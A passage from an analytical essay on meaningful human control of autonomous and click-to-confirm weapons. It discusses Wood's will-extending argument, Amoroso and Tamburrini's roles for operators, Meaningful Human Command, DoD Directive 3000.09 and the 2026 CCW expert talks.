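Wood's argument goes further than the objection requires. He argues that by setting limits beforehand, people can control even weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

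Some of these limits are physical. A drone carrying one grenade can't bring down a large building. A commander can also restrict the area and hours, raise the confidence threshold, upload markings that rule a target out, or require several sensors to agree. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. A commander who knows this can use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working but enemy tanks may still be in the field. Each limit narrows what the weapon might do, until what remains is close to what the commander wants. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".

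Wood's argument assumes that the people who deploy the weapon act in good faith, are competent to use it, know its limitations and respond to them, and can foresee reasonably well what it will do. He doesn't require them to eliminate risk. A grenadier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians may be inside. If they are, Wood says, the grenadier still controlled the grenade, but not all of its consequences.

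Wood also objects directly to the tracking condition. His example is an office thermostat that keeps the room at the temperature he chose. If a colleague with a medical condition is coming and the room is too cold for the colleague, that is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to it. Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat, and that if he forgets about the colleague, he has been careless. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons.

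This is a fair criticism of the passages in which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complain that autonomous weapons themselves can't follow the reasoning the law requires. It has less force against the condition as a whole, which covers the people as well as the device. An office worker who can learn about the visitor and turn the dial makes the arrangement responsive, even if he forgets on the day. Wood also considers a thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning. Wood can still say that the owner controls it, but if a sick colleague turns up unannounced at noon, nobody can warm the room in response. Likewise, if soldiers start to surrender when a weapon is already beyond recall, nobody can make it respond to their surrender.

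The last part of Wood's article complicates any defence of the click that cites him. He contrasts will-extending systems with "will-offloading" ones, to which people hand over their judgement, and his main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets. People who defer to such software, he writes, "are not meaningfully controlling anything", even if they make every strike decision. So he thinks a drone that nobody can recall may be under control, while a strike that a person approved may not be. This follows from when people do their thinking. Someone who launches a weapon beyond recall has to consider in advance what it might meet, whereas someone who receives a recommendation sees the conclusion first and can easily accept it without further thought.

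Wood accepts that good design and training can help people use recommendations without deferring to them. His distinction therefore fits the earlier comparison between the careful operator and the approver.

His treatment of unpredictable systems is less convincing. He writes that people control even these, and that their unpredictability may instead break the legal rule that attackers must be able to limit a weapon's effects. Yet his own conditions require reasonable foresight. The commander whose detector responds to dirt tracks wants to hit army vehicles and has chosen the area, the hours and the class with care. The drone then strikes bread vans, which the commander neither wanted nor had any reason to expect, so it is hard to see whose will those strikes extend.

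### Three jobs for the person who confirms

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe human control in terms of three roles that people should have in the use of a weapon. A person should be a safeguard who catches the weapon's failures, an "accountability attractor" who answers for the attack if it breaks the law, and a moral agent, so that a machine doesn't make decisions about human lives.

The operator with live video is a better safeguard than the gunner, who sees nothing that could reveal a wrong target. Amoroso and colleagues point out that researchers have found inputs that fool AI systems but that people would interpret correctly. An operator with a clear picture and enough time could catch some of these. But the pilot firing beyond visual range can compare several sources, while the operator may have only the picture the detector has already processed.

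The bread truck case showed that it may be unfair to blame the person named in the log, and the same is true of a gunner who fires at the wrong coordinates. With either weapon, it is often better to hold accountable the person who chose the target or set the pace.

The role of moral agent is harder to assess, because it depends on the dispute over near-time decisions. If somebody must consider each target before the attack, an observer who watches a group of soldiers and calls for fire meets the requirement, as does an operator who studies what is in the box and decides that the attack is justified. An operator who approves a box every two seconds doesn't meet it, and neither does a commander who only set the area, because the commander hasn't considered any particular person. Strikes with guided weapons don't always meet it either, since planners can send a missile to an address without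 thinking about who lives there.

Amoroso and colleagues extend the safeguard role to software that only gives advice. A person always takes the final decision there, but may be unable to check or dissent, as in the allegations about Lavender. Their condition therefore concerns what decision-makers are in a position to do:

- assess whether what the software claims to perceive is true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgement about its recommendation;
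- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it;
- filter its information and advice.

A 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for limits on the duration, scope and scale of autonomous weapons' use, and for people who can intervene or deactivate the weapon. A click-to-confirm drone needs both, because the software gives advice until the click and the weapon flies by itself after lock-on. The crew needs a proper chance to judge the target box before clicking, and then limits on what can happen during the approach.

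Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow users down at high-stakes decisions, and training to address "selective adherence", in which people accept a recommendation only if it confirms what they already believe. A slower interface would help the hypothetical crew only if they could keep the vehicle in view for more than ten seconds.

### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes a standard that would make the click much less important. It starts from mission command, in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and leave subordinates to decide how. The standard would treat capable machines as subordinates of this kind, within limits that the commander sets. One reason is that constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or exploit.

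In the worked example, an unmanned ground vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander chooses a partly concealed route. The vehicle must report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to request permission but has no connection, so it takes the detour because the commander wanted to save the soldier's life and avoid delay. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

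This seems a sensible way to run an evacuation, but later approval works there because the commander could still have changed the route once the link returned. If a drone strikes a truck outside its permitted area because the truck seems to fit the commander's aims, later approval can't change anything for the driver. The vehicle in the example can also compare routes and explain a problem. *Meaningful Human Command* lists the ability to interpret the commander's intent among the requirements, and a drone that only finds and follows vehicles lacks that ability. In a click-to-confirm strike, the commander's subordinate is still the operator.

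When mission command means using initiative to serve the commander's purpose, it supports a careful operator. A crew uses its initiative this way when it refuses to strike surrendering soldiers or asks whether a road has to stay open for Friday's buses. An artillery unit works in much the same way when its observer can decide that it no longer makes sense to strike a target.

The criticism of control depends on a narrow definition, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene, but the 2018 account doesn't require this. *Meaningful Human Command* also claims that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people made the decisions that led to the weapon's use. The bread truck strike had such a chain, from the developer to the operator, but no one in it understood both the detector's errors and their own accountability. Replacing "control" with "command" wouldn't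 remove the need for a commander who understands the machine.

### What official texts ask of the operator

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets "selected by an operator". Software may find and present possible targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The directive thus puts a click-to-confirm drone in the same category as many ordinary guided missiles, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't specify how long the operator must look or what she must know.

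It does set requirements for the weapon and its interface. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wood notes that this requires trained operators to be able to understand the system readily, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A screen could meet all of these requirements and still give the operator little information about how often its boxes are wrong.

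The international text comes from a group of experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

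The draft that delegates discussed that week was more specific. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarises the draft's paragraph on control. It called for a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on factors such as place, time, type of target and number of engagements. It also allowed only humans to change targets and mission parameters. A limit on the number of engagements would address the problem of an operator who approves 60 strikes an hour. But these are mostly duties of commanders and designers, and the summary mentions no check that the person confirming a target must perform. Human Rights Watch also says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, so the draft's list may not match what the final report requires.

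Delegates also disagreed about what the references to control add to existing law. The group prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which replaced "meaningful human control" in these talks. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the phrase in an earlier draft from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey nevertheless stated its understanding that the references set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

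The experts come closest to a comparison with guided weapons when they dispute which weapons the text should exclude. In a third United Nations transcript, one delegate objects to wording that would exclude a weapon only if personnel had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. The delegate argues that determining the target is enough, because the people planning or carrying out the attack have then already made the critical judgement. This argument applies to a gunner's shell and to a missile aimed at an aircraft that the pilot has identified. It applies to a click-to-confirm strike only if approving the detector's proposal counts as determining the target, which is disputed.

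Governments have time to settle this. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November a conference of the treaty's members gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.
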